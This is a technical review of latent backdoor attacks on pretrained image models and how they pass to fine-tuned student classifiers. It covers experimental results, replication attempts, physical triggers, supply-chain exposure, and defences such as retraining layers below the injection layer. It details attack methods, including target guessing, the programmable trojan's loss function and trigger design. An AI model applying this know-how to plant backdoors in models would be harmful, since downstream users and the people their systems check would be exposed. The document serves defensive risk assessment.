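|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 45.22% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 0.04% |

In the first two rows, the student's training images included some that the attacker had used. The student in the last row had learned the digit 2 almost perfectly, but the trigger had almost no effect. This is only indirect evidence about the latent backdoor, because the attack was different and the students retrained every layer. But the trigger could easily fail with frozen layers too. A handwritten 2 and a 2 on a front door probably have different features at the injection layer, and the student learns only the features of the images it trains on. Smaller differences don't necessarily stop the attack, which also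 worked when the attacker's pictures of the target came from phone cameras or web searches.

### The four experiments of 2019

Yao and colleagues tested the whole process on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. For each task, they picked one of the student's classes at random as the target and kept the attacker's pictures of it out of the student's training data. They trained one student from the tampered teacher and another from the clean one. The injection layer was always the last frozen layer ($K_t=K$).

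| Student task | Classes | Training images | Layers frozen | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, tampered teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | 5 | 30,000 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 17 | 3,650 | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 65 | 6,000 | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 520 | 8,000 | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

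The triggered test images came from outside the student's training task. The digit student, trained only on 5 to 9, was tested on triggered images of 0 to 4. The traffic-sign student was tested on 340 German signs, and the other two on the faces or irises of people they had not been trained to recognize. This matches the scenario of a stranger trying to enter a building. It also prevents real images of the target from inflating the attack success rate.

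The student has to label every image, even one from outside its classes, so it would probably give a few of these the target's label without any trigger. With five digits, random guessing would do so one time in five. Yao and colleagues do not report this baseline, though it could hardly explain success rates near 100%. They also tried triggered images from the student's own test data and write that the success rate matched, but give no figures.

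The results contradict one detail of the proof. If the student classified triggered images as the target "with the same probability" as its accuracy, it would have done this for about 86% of the triggered traffic signs, but it did so for all of them. The success rate was also higher than the accuracy for faces and irises. This is likely because the attacker aims every triggered image at the target's average features, while genuine images of the target are more scattered and some lie near a boundary. The accuracy is also an average over all classes, so it may not describe the target class. A student that makes many mistakes on clean images can still classify every triggered image as the target.

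Yao and colleagues call the clean accuracy of the two sets of students comparable. That is fair for three of the tasks, where the student of the tampered teacher did slightly better, though differences of about a point mean little with one target per task and no measure of variation. It is generous for the face task, where accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, more than tripling the error rate.

A company with only the tampered model would have nothing to compare it with and might accept 91.8%. A better-informed buyer could be suspicious, because Wang and colleagues had already reported 98.00% for a 65-person student built from VGG-Face with the same number of frozen layers.

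Further results for faces and irises give some idea of where the loss comes from:

| Student | Injection layer $K_t$ | Frozen layers $K$ | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, tampered teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 14 | 14 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| Faces | 14 | 15 | 100% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Faces | 15 | 15 | 100% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 14 | 14 | 100% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
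| Irises | 14 | 15 | 100% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| Irises | 15 | 15 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

(The paper gives both 97.4% and 97.7% for the clean face student with 14 frozen layers, so the loss there is 5.6 or 5.9 points.)

When the student froze 15 layers, moving the injection layer from 14 to 15 cut the loss of clean accuracy for faces from 6.0 points to 3.4 and removed it for irises. An attacker who wants the backdoor in a lower layer may therefore have to accept a less accurate student. Yao and colleagues probably increased the loss for faces by retraining the teacher on only 31 of its celebrities, plus the target, to save computing. An attacker with more computing power might avoid much of the loss, so good clean accuracy does not prove that a teacher is safe.

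The attack's success rate stayed at 100% whether the user retrained one layer of the student or two. This also supports the lemma that the backdoor works however the user trains the upper layers, but the test was mild because the retrained part was small and simple.

### Attempts by other groups

A proper replication of the 2019 result needs a target that the teacher has no label for, a student that adds that label, and frozen layers up to $K_t$. At least three other groups have implemented the attack. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a public platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. Jin and colleagues rebuilt it as a baseline for their own attack. Jeroen Overschie and Remco van Buijtenen implemented it in *neural network backdoors*, a project for a master's course at the University of Groningen.

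| Implementation | Target class absent from the teacher | Layers up to $K_t$ frozen | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, only the classifier retrained | No | Yes | 100% |
| Pang and colleagues, every layer retrained | No | No | 95.3% |
| Jin and colleagues, aerial photographs | Yes | No | 2.26% |
| *neural network backdoors* | Yes | Not stated | Not reported |

No row combines an absent target, frozen layers and a measured success rate, so none of these projects confirms or refutes the 2019 figures.

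Pang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten everyday classes, both to build the backdoored model and to retrain it, so the target class was present from the start. TrojanZoo's developers note in its documentation that their version uses the original method for computing the trigger and adjusting the weights, but leaves out the transfer from teacher to student and the new task. Their 95.3% after retraining every layer therefore shows only that the backdoor survives more training on the same task, which should change the weights little.

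Another of their tests does support part of the lemma. They put different kinds of classifier on top of the model's features, including a support vector machine and a random forest, which work quite differently from a neural network's output layer. The attacker did not know which one the user would choose. The latent backdoor succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with each, while *BadNets* ranged from 64.7% to 73.5%. Once the features match closely enough, the choice of classifier seems to matter very little.

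Pang and colleagues also moved attacks from a ten-class version of ImageNet to CIFAR-10, where the latent backdoor's success rate was 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes. They suggest that the stronger attacks fit the trigger and the model too closely to the original data. If CIFAR-10 had no class with the same meaning as the target, the lemma would not predict success, but the missing class alone would not explain why *BadNets* reached 77.0% in the same test.

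Jin and colleagues did test a real change of task. Their teacher was trained on ImageNet, and the student sorted aerial photographs into 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The attack succeeded 2.26% of the time, almost exactly the one in 45 expected by chance, so the trigger had no visible effect. However, this student retrained every layer, which breaks the lemma's first condition. In their comparison of trigger patterns, they also limited the latent backdoor's trigger to faint changes in the image, whereas the 2019 attack used a patch of unrestricted colours. The failure shows how much the attack depends on its assumptions but is not evidence against the lemma.

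The Groningen project is closest to the original story. Its teacher recognises 120 breeds of dog, the trigger is a pair of glasses on the dog, and the target is Donald Trump, whom only the student learns to recognise. Overschie and van Buijtenen built both models and a demonstration that runs in a web browser. Their project is evidence that people outside the original team could follow the method with a different network, but its description gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the backdoor worked.

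## Judging whether a planned student is exposed

A company can judge much of the danger before it trains anything, because a latent backdoor asks a lot of the attacker. The attacker needs a chance to alter the teacher, a correct guess about one of the student's classes, pictures of that class, and a way to show the finished student an image with the trigger. If any of these is out of reach, the attack fails. The company can therefore ask:

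1. Who could have altered the teacher before the company downloaded it?
2. Could an outsider foresee a class that somebody would want to imitate?
3. Could that outsider get pictures of it?
4. Could the outsider show the student an image with the trigger?

The company also chooses how many layers to retrain, which can stop the attack even if all four answers are bad.

### Who could have altered the teacher

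Developers commonly built on strangers' models before anyone had described a latent backdoor. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that of 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular pretrained image networks.

Many vision models now come from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload a model. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), a comparison of models for retinal images, took all its pretrained weights from there. The general-purpose models came from the accounts of Google, Meta and Microsoft. The three specialised retinal models came from an account whose name doesn't identify an institution. Nothing suggests a problem with those files, but a user would need more than the account name to find out who had handled them.

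The publisher may also be several steps removed from whoever trained the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original. Each round adds someone who could have changed the weights. Records can also be incomplete. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) gathered vision models from Hugging Face and had to allow for ones whose training data and performance were unknown. It left out models that had missing weights, were badly saved, or needed to run outside code to load.

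A student can be exposed even if its teacher is a general-purpose or well-known model. Jin and colleagues point out that a tampered teacher can pass for an ordinary ImageNet model, and Yao and colleagues also consider an insider who swaps the published file. An update can also introduce a backdoor, because a developer who checked the first version may install the next one without checking it.

The company has a good answer to the first question if it trusts the original publisher and can confirm that its file is identical to the one that publisher released, for example by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents). A match rules out changes made after publication, but not changes made by the publisher.

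### Could an outsider foresee the class?

The company should look for labels that are valuable to receive, such as an employee with access to the building or "no tumour" in a screening system.

The traffic-sign example shows how easy it is to get the direction of the attack wrong. Yao and colleagues describe a sticker on a speed-limit sign that makes a self-driving car see a stop sign and brake abruptly. In Yao's dissertation, the sticker is instead on a stop sign, and the car drives into the junction. The experiment targeted the stop-sign class, so it matches only the first version. To cause the accident in the dissertation, the attacker would have to target the speed-limit class.

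The attacker can guess the target long in advance. Yao and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to fool a future White House face-recognition system but doesn't yet know who the president will be. The attacker puts several latent backdoors into one teacher, each aimed at a different candidate. In their test, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine. The student's clean accuracy hardly changed.

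An attacker can gain by targeting more classes even though the success rate falls to 60%. Suppose that nine candidates are equally likely to win and that the 60% applies evenly to all of them. An attacker who targets three has a one-in-three chance of including the winner, so the overall chance of success is about 33%. An attacker who targets all nine has a 60% chance. A company is therefore not safe merely because an outsider would have to choose among a handful of plausible classes.

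But the attacker has to guess more than the general subject. Even the 2026 attack by Jin and colleagues, which works when the attacker's images differ somewhat from the student's, requires the attacker to foresee the kind of task and the target class.

### Could the outsider get pictures of it?

In 2019, Yao and colleagues found that a single picture of the target was often enough for the attack to work. Their four main experiments had used 3 to 50 pictures, with success rates close to 100%. They repeated these experiments with one picture and averaged the results over 20 different pictures (16 for irises).

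| Student task | Mean attack success rate with one picture | Clean accuracy, tampered teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.6% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 70.1% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 92.4% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 78.6% | 91.1% | 90.4% |

They attribute the poor result for digits to the size of the model, since a larger network has more freedom to rearrange its features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the face and iris attacks used the same 16-layer network and still differed by 14 points. Some pictures probably represent their class better than others. The averages also don't show how the failures were distributed. A mean of 70.1% could come from all the pictures working fairly well, or from most working every time and the rest never working.

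In those experiments, the attacker's pictures came from the same collection as the student's. Yao and colleagues then tried three cases in which they did not:

| Student task | Attacker's pictures of the target | Student's training pictures | Success with all the pictures | Mean success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US traffic signs | 10 or 16 phone photographs of stop signs | A public collection of US signs | 100% | 67.1% |
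| Irises of 8 people | 5 irises cropped from headshots on Google | 160 phone photographs | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Politicians, 13 classes | 10 low-resolution headshots from Google | 1,700 frames from high-resolution YouTube videos | 99.8% | 90.0% |

(The paper gives both 10 and 16 as the number of stop-sign photographs, and the dissertation repeats both. Little depends on it, given how well a single photograph worked.)

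With one picture, changing the source lowered the success rate by only about 2 or 3 points in each case. The comparison is loose because the targets and some of the students also differed. But it suggests the number of pictures mattered more than their source, as long as they showed the same thing in roughly the same way.

For these tests, Yao and colleagues do not report how accurate the same students would have been with a clean teacher, so the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. They again omit the success rate without a trigger, and for the iris student random guessing alone would succeed one time in eight. In all three tests, the attacker had also guessed the number of frozen layers exactly.

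Keeping its own training photographs secret therefore gives the company little protection if similar ones exist elsewhere. A senior employee's page on the company's website is already enough. The attacker doesn't need many other faces either, since the 2019 attack still succeeded 83.6% of the time with the faces of just two other people. The answer to the third question is "no" only where outsiders cannot see the thing to be recognized, or where the student's input comes from equipment they can't imitate.

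### Could the outsider show the student the trigger?

In these tests, only the pictures of the target came from the real world. The researchers added the triggers by editing the image files. Yao later called this assumption unrealistic, because an attacker standing in front of a door camera cannot change the pixels it records.

The assumption is realistic for some systems, though. If customers prove who they are by uploading a selfie, an attacker can edit the file before uploading it. The company should therefore find out who controls the image between the camera and the student.

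Where the attacker has no such control, the trigger has to be a physical object. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven such objects in face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without the objects on. They made the students by retraining the last two layers of teachers trained on celebrity faces. They planted the backdoor in the student's own training data, not in the teacher. A quarter of that data showed someone wearing the trigger and carried the target's name.

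| Object worn | Attack success, VGG16 | Attack success, DenseNet | Attack success, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Without a trigger, the students picked the target about 10% of the time, as expected with ten people. Earrings were the least effective trigger overall, and their 85% success rate on DenseNet came with a clean accuracy of only 63%. They did worst because of their position, as these models rely mostly on the middle of the face. Moving the earrings there raised their success rate on VGG16 to 99%. Sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when they were moved off the face.

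Wenger and colleagues conclude that physical backdoors are a serious threat. Yao's dissertation, which has a chapter on the same line of research, calls physical attacks "much more challenging" than the literature had suggested. These views are compatible because an attacker can succeed with a conspicuous object on the face but has few discreet options. The dissertation also reports that objects resembling the trigger could set off the backdoor by accident, which might alert the system's owner.

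Neither study tested a physical trigger with a latent backdoor, and a physical trigger that works with poisoned labels may not work with a latent backdoor. An attacker who can poison the student's data may be able to use almost any object, because the student learns to associate it with the target label during training. The latent backdoor needs colours computed for the target, so ordinary sunglasses may fail just as plain coloured patches did. The attacker could print the computed patch and wear it, but the print would have to stay effective as the light and the angle changed.

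When Wenger and colleagues trained students on photographs with sunglasses or bandanas pasted in digitally, the real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones, which favours the attacker. A student that sees only live camera images is probably at lower risk from a latent backdoor, but nobody has shown that it is safe.

Preparing an ordinary physical backdoor has also become easier. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to find everyday objects that already appear alongside suitable classes in public collections such as ImageNet, so the attacker does not need to photograph volunteers. Defenders have made some progress too. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for identifying the trigger in a compromised face-recognition network. The method put the true trigger among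 its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Attackers who know less about the student

Two older attacks require the attacker to anticipate less than the latent backdoor does, so the teacher could still have been tampered with in another way even if the answer to the second question is "no".

The model-reuse attack of Ji, Zhang and colleagues targets one particular input. For example, the attacker might choose a photograph of themselves and one reference picture of the person they want to impersonate. The attacker does not need to know the student's other classes, its training data or the design of its upper layers. The attacker's photograph is the trigger, so it needs no added pattern.

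To build the attack, they make slightly noisy copies of both pictures and look for the features that matter most to each. The score for feature $i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average over the copies and $\sigma_i$ is how much it varies among them. A feature that is strong and steady gets a high score, and the student will probably rely on it. The attacker then changes a small share of the teacher's weights. The changes push the chosen photograph's important features towards those of the reference picture while disturbing the reference picture itself as little as possible.

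With the best settings, students that had retrained every layer gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98% of the chosen skin-lesion images, 96% of the spoken digits and 97% of the faces. Their clean accuracy was within 0.6 points of that of students whose teacher had no backdoor. In the skin-lesion task, the attacker could also target ten chosen images through one teacher, and the student misdiagnosed all ten as intended in 90% of trials.

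The experiments favored the attacker because both the chosen input and the reference picture came from the student's test data, so they closely resembled its training data. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested noisy or blurred copies, but not new photographs of the same person. The attack is therefore most worrying where the student will process a known file again, such as a stored passport photograph. The attacker also needs a picture of the desired class. Without one, they can cause a wrong answer but can't choose which one if the task has more than two classes.

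The programmable trojan goes further and lets the attacker choose the target after the student is in use. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, train a second network, called a generator, together with the tampered teacher. The generator takes a picture of any target and turns it into a small patch. The teacher learns to respond to the patch as though it were seeing the target. Write $T_\theta$ for the layers that users will copy, $C$ for the teacher's original upper layers and $G_\gamma$ for the generator, where $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights that training may change. If $x$ is an ordinary picture with label $y$, and $x'$ a target picture with label $y'$, the attacker looks for weights that minimise

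$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(C(T_\theta(x)),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(C(T_\theta(x\oplus G_\gamma(x'))),\,y'\big)$$

Here $x\oplus G_\gamma(x')$ means the ordinary picture with the patch stamped on it at a random place, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the teacher accurate, and the second makes the patch work. Training uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker hopes the generator will learn a general way to encode what a picture shows, so that it also works for classes it wasn't trained on.

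It did so only in part. Ji, Liu and colleagues built a student that sorts five kinds of flower, with the copied layers frozen:

| | Student of the clean teacher | Student of the tampered teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.70% | 91.56% |
| Patched images given their true label | 87.24% | Not reported |
| Patched images given the attacker's label | 3.14% | 38.15% |

The first column is the control that the latent backdoor experiments lack. The student of the clean teacher got 12.76% of the patched images wrong. Spread evenly over the four wrong flowers, those errors would give the attacker's label 3.19% of the time, almost exactly what happened. So this patch did not steer the student of the clean teacher at all, and the attack depended on the altered weights. (A patch computed specifically for the clean teacher might have done better.)

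When the user also retrained the copied layers, the attack success rate fell to 18.20% and clean accuracy rose to 95.24%. The paper's text gives a range of 17% to 29% for the same setting. The 18.20% is ambiguous, though Ji, Liu and colleagues take this result as evidence that the trojan survives. If the patch only confused the student into choosing one of the four wrong flowers at random, the student would pick the attacker's choice about 25% of the time. The 38.15% is clearly above that level, so the attacker must have had real control. The 18.20% is below it, and one can't tell how much control was left without knowing what share of patched images kept their true label. Larger training steps removed the trojan but also lowered the student's clean accuracy.

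A success rate of 38.15% would still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in three tries about 76% of the time ($1-0.6185^3$). Limiting failed attempts would therefore help, as would a log that shows repeated failures.

### Known cases and official guidance

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists three real poisoning cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused the service to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and none of the cases involved a latent backdoor.

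As of December 2026, researchers seem to have built all the published latent backdoors for experiments. This is only weak evidence that no others exist, because a successful break-in would look like an ordinary misidentification. NIST also observes that poisoning is hard because the attacker needs control over training. That is less of an obstacle here, since the supplier of a teacher model usually had that control.

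Scanning downloaded models would not clearly show how many have been tampered with. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural" backdoors, patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. A working trigger in a downloaded model is therefore a reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

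The four questions are still needed despite official guidance. NIST notes that techniques exist for inspecting and cleaning models with backdoors, but it calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

### Two planned students

A company wants its finance staff to approve large payments by uploading a selfie. The developer has found a face-recognition teacher model on a personal account, described as an improved version of a well-known model, and plans to train only the last layer.

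All four answers suggest that the student is exposed. The account's owner or whoever made the previous version could have altered the weights. An outsider could easily guess that the finance director will be one of the classes. The director's photograph is on the company's website, and in the closest 2019 test, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with ten online headshots and 90.0% with one. The attacker can also edit the selfie before uploading it, so the digital trigger used in those experiments would work unchanged.

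The teacher may not have a backdoor, but if it did, nothing in the plan would stop it. The simplest improvement is to get the original model from its publisher and confirm that the file matches. Accepting only live images from a camera the company controls would also help, although the evidence for that is weaker.

A factory makes ceramic parts for its own machines and wants to sort them by six kinds of firing defect. The camera sits in a closed cabinet, the pictures never leave the site, and the parts are not for sale. The developer uses a general ImageNet model from an unknown uploader and trains only the last layer.

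The first answer is as bad as before, since anyone might have altered the teacher. But an outsider has no reason to expect these classes, no pictures of them and no way to put a trigger in the cabinet, so the planned student is not exposed to a latent backdoor from outside. An attacker using the programmable trojan would not need to foresee the class, but would still need a picture of the target and a way to get the patch in front of the camera. An employee might have both, but would have to be working with the person who altered the teacher to carry out the attack.

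The assessment holds only as long as those facts stay the same. If the factory published its pictures as a test collection, started selling the parts or let customers send in their own photographs, some of the answers would change, and the teacher's unknown origin would start to matter. Replacing the teacher with a verified copy now would take very little effort.

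## Choosing how many layers to retrain

Both companies planned to train only the last layer, the choice that suits an attacker best. The 2019 attack works only if the student keeps every layer up to the injection layer, $K_t$, exactly as the supplier delivered it. The builder chooses the number of frozen layers, $K$, and the attacker can't respond by moving the backdoor to another layer once the builder has downloaded the teacher. $K$ is therefore the builder's most important training decision for defending against this attack.

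### Why the injection layer is the boundary

Retraining only the layers above $K_t$ leaves the feature match intact. The company has no photographs containing the trigger, so it cannot train those layers to distinguish a stranger with the trigger from the target.

Retraining $K_t$ as well puts the match itself at risk, because the match depends on the exact weights in that layer. Let $W$ stand for those weights, $a$ for the features that the layer receives for a triggered photograph, and $a_t$ for those it receives for a clean photograph of the target. The layer multiplies its input by $W$. (It usually then sets negative results to zero, which complicates the argument without changing it much.) The attacker has arranged that $Wa \approx Wa_t$, although $a$ and $a_t$ may be quite different. If student training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the gap between the two outputs becomes

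$$(W+\Delta W)(a-a_t)\;\approx\;\Delta W\,(a-a_t)$$

For example, take a layer with a single output and the weights $(3,1)$. Its input is $(1,4)$ for the target's photograph and $(2,1)$ for the triggered one, and both produce 7. Training then changes the weights to $(3.5,\,0.8)$. The target's photograph now produces 6.7 and the triggered one 7.8, so the two outputs no longer match.

Retraining a layer below $K_t$ does similar damage, but by changing $a$ and $a_t$. The attacker fitted $W$ to their old values.

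In both cases, the student's training damages the match only as a side effect. How much of the match survives depends on how far the weights happen to move, so unfreezing a layer does little good if training barely changes it. If training had moved the weights only a tenth as far in the example, to $(3.05,\,0.98)$, the gap would have been 0.11 instead of 1.1, and the attack might still have worked. Small changes like this are probably why Pang and colleagues' version of the backdoor survived when they retrained every layer on a task the model could already do.

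### The 2019 layer experiment

Yao and colleagues tested this on their 16-layer face model, which they chose because the attack worked best on faces. They put the backdoor in layer 14 and trained students with 0 to 15 frozen layers. The table shows these results along with those from their separate test of different injection layers.

| Frozen layers $K$ | Layers retrained | Attack success, $K_t=14$ | Attack success, $K_t=15$ |
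|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 15 and 16 | 100% | Not reported |
| 13 | 14 to 16 | Attack fails, according to the slides | Not reported |
| 12 or fewer | 13 to 16, or more | 0% | Not reported |

The row for 13 frozen layers matters because the paper is unclear about it. It reports that success fell to 0% when the student retrained "any layer earlier than" $K_t$, which leaves out the case where $K_t$ is the lowest layer retrained. In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues settle the point: the defence works when the retrained layers include the attacker's layer. A builder therefore needs

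$$K < K_t$$

and a mistake of one layer is enough to lose all the protection. The paper's own advice invites that mistake. It suggests estimating the earliest layer an attacker could use and then retraining "the layers after that". Someone who took this literally with a backdoor in layer 14 would retrain layers 15 and 16, and the attack would succeed every time.

The experiment covers one model, one task and one injection layer, and the retrained layers always formed a block at the top. It doesn't vary the size of the training steps, so it can't show how small they could be before the backdoor began to survive retraining of layer 14. But the change from 100% to 0% is too large to put down to chance, and the mechanism predicts it.

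### What the protection costs in accuracy

The face student became less accurate as it retrained more layers on the same amount of data. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a student with too little data learns accidental details of its training pictures.

The accuracies appear only as a curve, without a table of values. Yao's dissertation reproduces the curve, whose accuracy axis runs only from 80% to 100%. The student scored 91.8% with 14 frozen layers, so full fine-tuning can have lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points.

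Wang and colleagues found a loss of 22 points in a very similar 2018 face test with almost the same number of photographs per person, so the training settings probably played a large part.

The design of the face model may also have made retraining unusually difficult. Layer 14 has about 103 million weights, while the 13 layers below it have about 15 million in total. A builder who wanted to break a backdoor in layer 14 therefore had to retrain by far the largest layer in the network on 6,000 photographs. In most current vision models, no single layer holds most of the weights.

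More recent results suggest that full fine-tuning now often improves accuracy. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025) compared methods on a small set of images showing 47 kinds of texture. All the teachers were trained on ImageNet. For each method, they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and the weight decay, which discourages large weights. The last column shows results for low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network.

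| Teacher | Only a new last layer | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision | 70.21% | 75.16% | 73.88% |
| ConvNeXt | 70.90% | 73.18% | 76.60% |
| VMamba | 67.45% | 73.30% | 75.00% |
| DeiT | 68.56% | 72.98% | 74.68% |
| ViT | 71.38% | 75.32% | 77.02% |
| Swin | 77.07% | 79.63% | 81.33% |

Full fine-tuning beat training the last layer with every teacher, by between 2.3 and 5.9 points. Adapters did better still with five of the six. (In four of those five cases the margin is exactly 1.70 points, an odd coincidence that makes the precise figures a little hard to trust.)

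With more data, the gap can be larger. *Visual prompting reimagined* (2026) used the full training sets for 19 tasks, divided into three groups. The group averages were between 91% and 94% for full fine-tuning, and between 79% and 88% for training only the last layer. In *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025), full fine-tuning also had the highest accuracy in both scenarios, although a method that trained less than 0.14% as many weights came close.

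However, *1%>100%* (2026) still found the old pattern in object detection on Pascal VOC, a fairly simple dataset that the paper treats as a case of scarce data. Every method that trained only a small share of the weights beat full fine-tuning there. None of these newer comparisons covers face recognition, where the teacher's features may already suit the task so well that retraining can only harm them.

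It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better training methods rather than better teachers. One method that may have contributed is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Hergenröther and Orvieto tested automatic augmentation only with visual prompting, which freezes the whole teacher and learns a change to the input pictures instead. Augmentation raised accuracy from 67.87% to 68.65%, the smallest gain of any technique they tried.

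Retraining every layer made the student less accurate with the 2019 face model, but it often doesn't with current teachers. A builder can check by training one student with every layer retrained and another with only some retrained, then testing both on pictures not used in training.

A more predictable objection is that full fine-tuning takes more memory and time. Full fine-tuning of VMamba, one of the teachers in the table, needed 72.3 GB of graphics memory, compared with 11.2 GB for training only the last layer. Each pass through the data took 49 seconds instead of 36. Renting a larger graphics processor for a small job like this is usually affordable, so memory alone is a poor reason to leave an unverified teacher's layers frozen.

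### Trying to guess the attacker's layer

If full fine-tuning does reduce accuracy too much, the builder could retrain only as many layers as needed to stop the attack, but that number depends on $K_t$, which the builder does not know.

Yao and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the lowest layer at which a practical attacker could inject a backdoor. The builder can study the teacher's architecture, or carry out the attack on the downloaded teacher at lower and lower layers until it stops working. The builder then retrains the estimated layer and every layer above it.

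In the simulation, the company knows which classes its student will have and owns good pictures of them, whereas a real attacker has to guess the classes and find pictures elsewhere. If the company can't make the attack work at layer 10 despite these advantages, a casual attacker probably can't either.

But a failed simulation shows only that the company could not make the attack work with its own skill and computing power. Yao and colleagues concede that a better-equipped attacker might succeed at a lower layer, and that the builder might then have to retrain the whole model. The result also depends on the trigger. A larger patch than the 2019 corner square, or one in the middle of the picture, would affect more of the features in low convolutional layers and might work there.

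The company also has to decide what counts as a failed attack. If it uses the minimum success rate an attacker would accept, it will stop too early. Suppose the attack succeeds 95% of the time at layer 14 and 30% at layer 12. An attacker might reject layer 12 as unreliable, but 30% is still dangerous in a system that allows several attempts. The company should keep moving to lower layers until the trigger has no more effect than chance, and then leave a margin of a few layers.

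The supplier's instructions do not help locate the boundary. An attacker would recommend freezing at least the first $K_t$ layers but may recommend freezing more, so retraining one layer more than the instructions suggest may not be enough. If the backdoor is in layer 14 and the supplier recommends freezing 15 layers, a user who freezes only 14 still gets a backdoor that works every time.

Estimating the layer also takes effort, since for each candidate layer the builder has to alter a copy of the teacher, train a student from it and test the result. For most builders, full fine-tuning is simpler and protects better against this attack. The estimate is worth considering mainly when full fine-tuning has clearly failed and the builder can't replace the teacher.

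### How current methods compare

The evidence on the original latent backdoor is uneven across the methods that people use to adapt vision models today.

| Method | Measured for the original latent backdoor | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer on a frozen encoder | 96.6% success for digits, 100% for faces and irises (2019) | Current encoders are also exposed, if an attacker can build the feature match in them |
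| Partial tuning | Faces: 100% success with $K_t$ frozen, and 0% once training reached below it (2019) | The boundary is the same in other architectures |
| Low-rank adapters | Nothing | The backdoor could survive or fail |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% for faces (2019), and flip rates of 2.5% or less in five later tests (2026) | Very short or gentle training might leave the match intact |

**Frozen encoders.** An encoder is a teacher without its output layer. Training a new last layer on top of one takes little compute and is popular. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) notes that BadEncoder and other attacks on image encoders normally assume that the user freezes the encoder and trains only a classifier.

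The measurements of the 2019 attack come from older convolutional networks. The student inherits frozen layers exactly in any architecture, so a backdoor in those layers should also pass to the student in newer ones. Nobody seems to have measured how easily an attacker can match the features inside a large modern encoder while keeping it working normally.

The 2019 rule of thumb, that the attack starts to work around the first fully connected layer, does not carry over to vision transformers. These models cut the picture into patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer. A trigger in the corner can therefore affect features across the picture almost immediately, which removes one likely obstacle to injecting a backdoor in a low layer. An attacker might still fail there for other reasons. Until somebody tests this, a builder who retrains only the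 top few blocks of a transformer has no good reason to assume that the backdoor lies within them.

**Low-rank adapters.** The best-known kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights $W$ alone and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ (the rank) is typically a small number. Writing $d$ for the difference $a-a_t$ between what the injection layer receives for a triggered photograph and for the target, the gap in its output becomes

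$$(W+BA)\,d\;\approx\;B(Ad)$$

This is zero if none of the $r$ rows of $A$ responds to $d$. Training fits those rows to the student's task using clean pictures, so whether they respond to $d$ is largely chance. But a user may attach adapters to many layers, and small changes can add up. If all the adapters are above $K_t$, the match is certain to survive.

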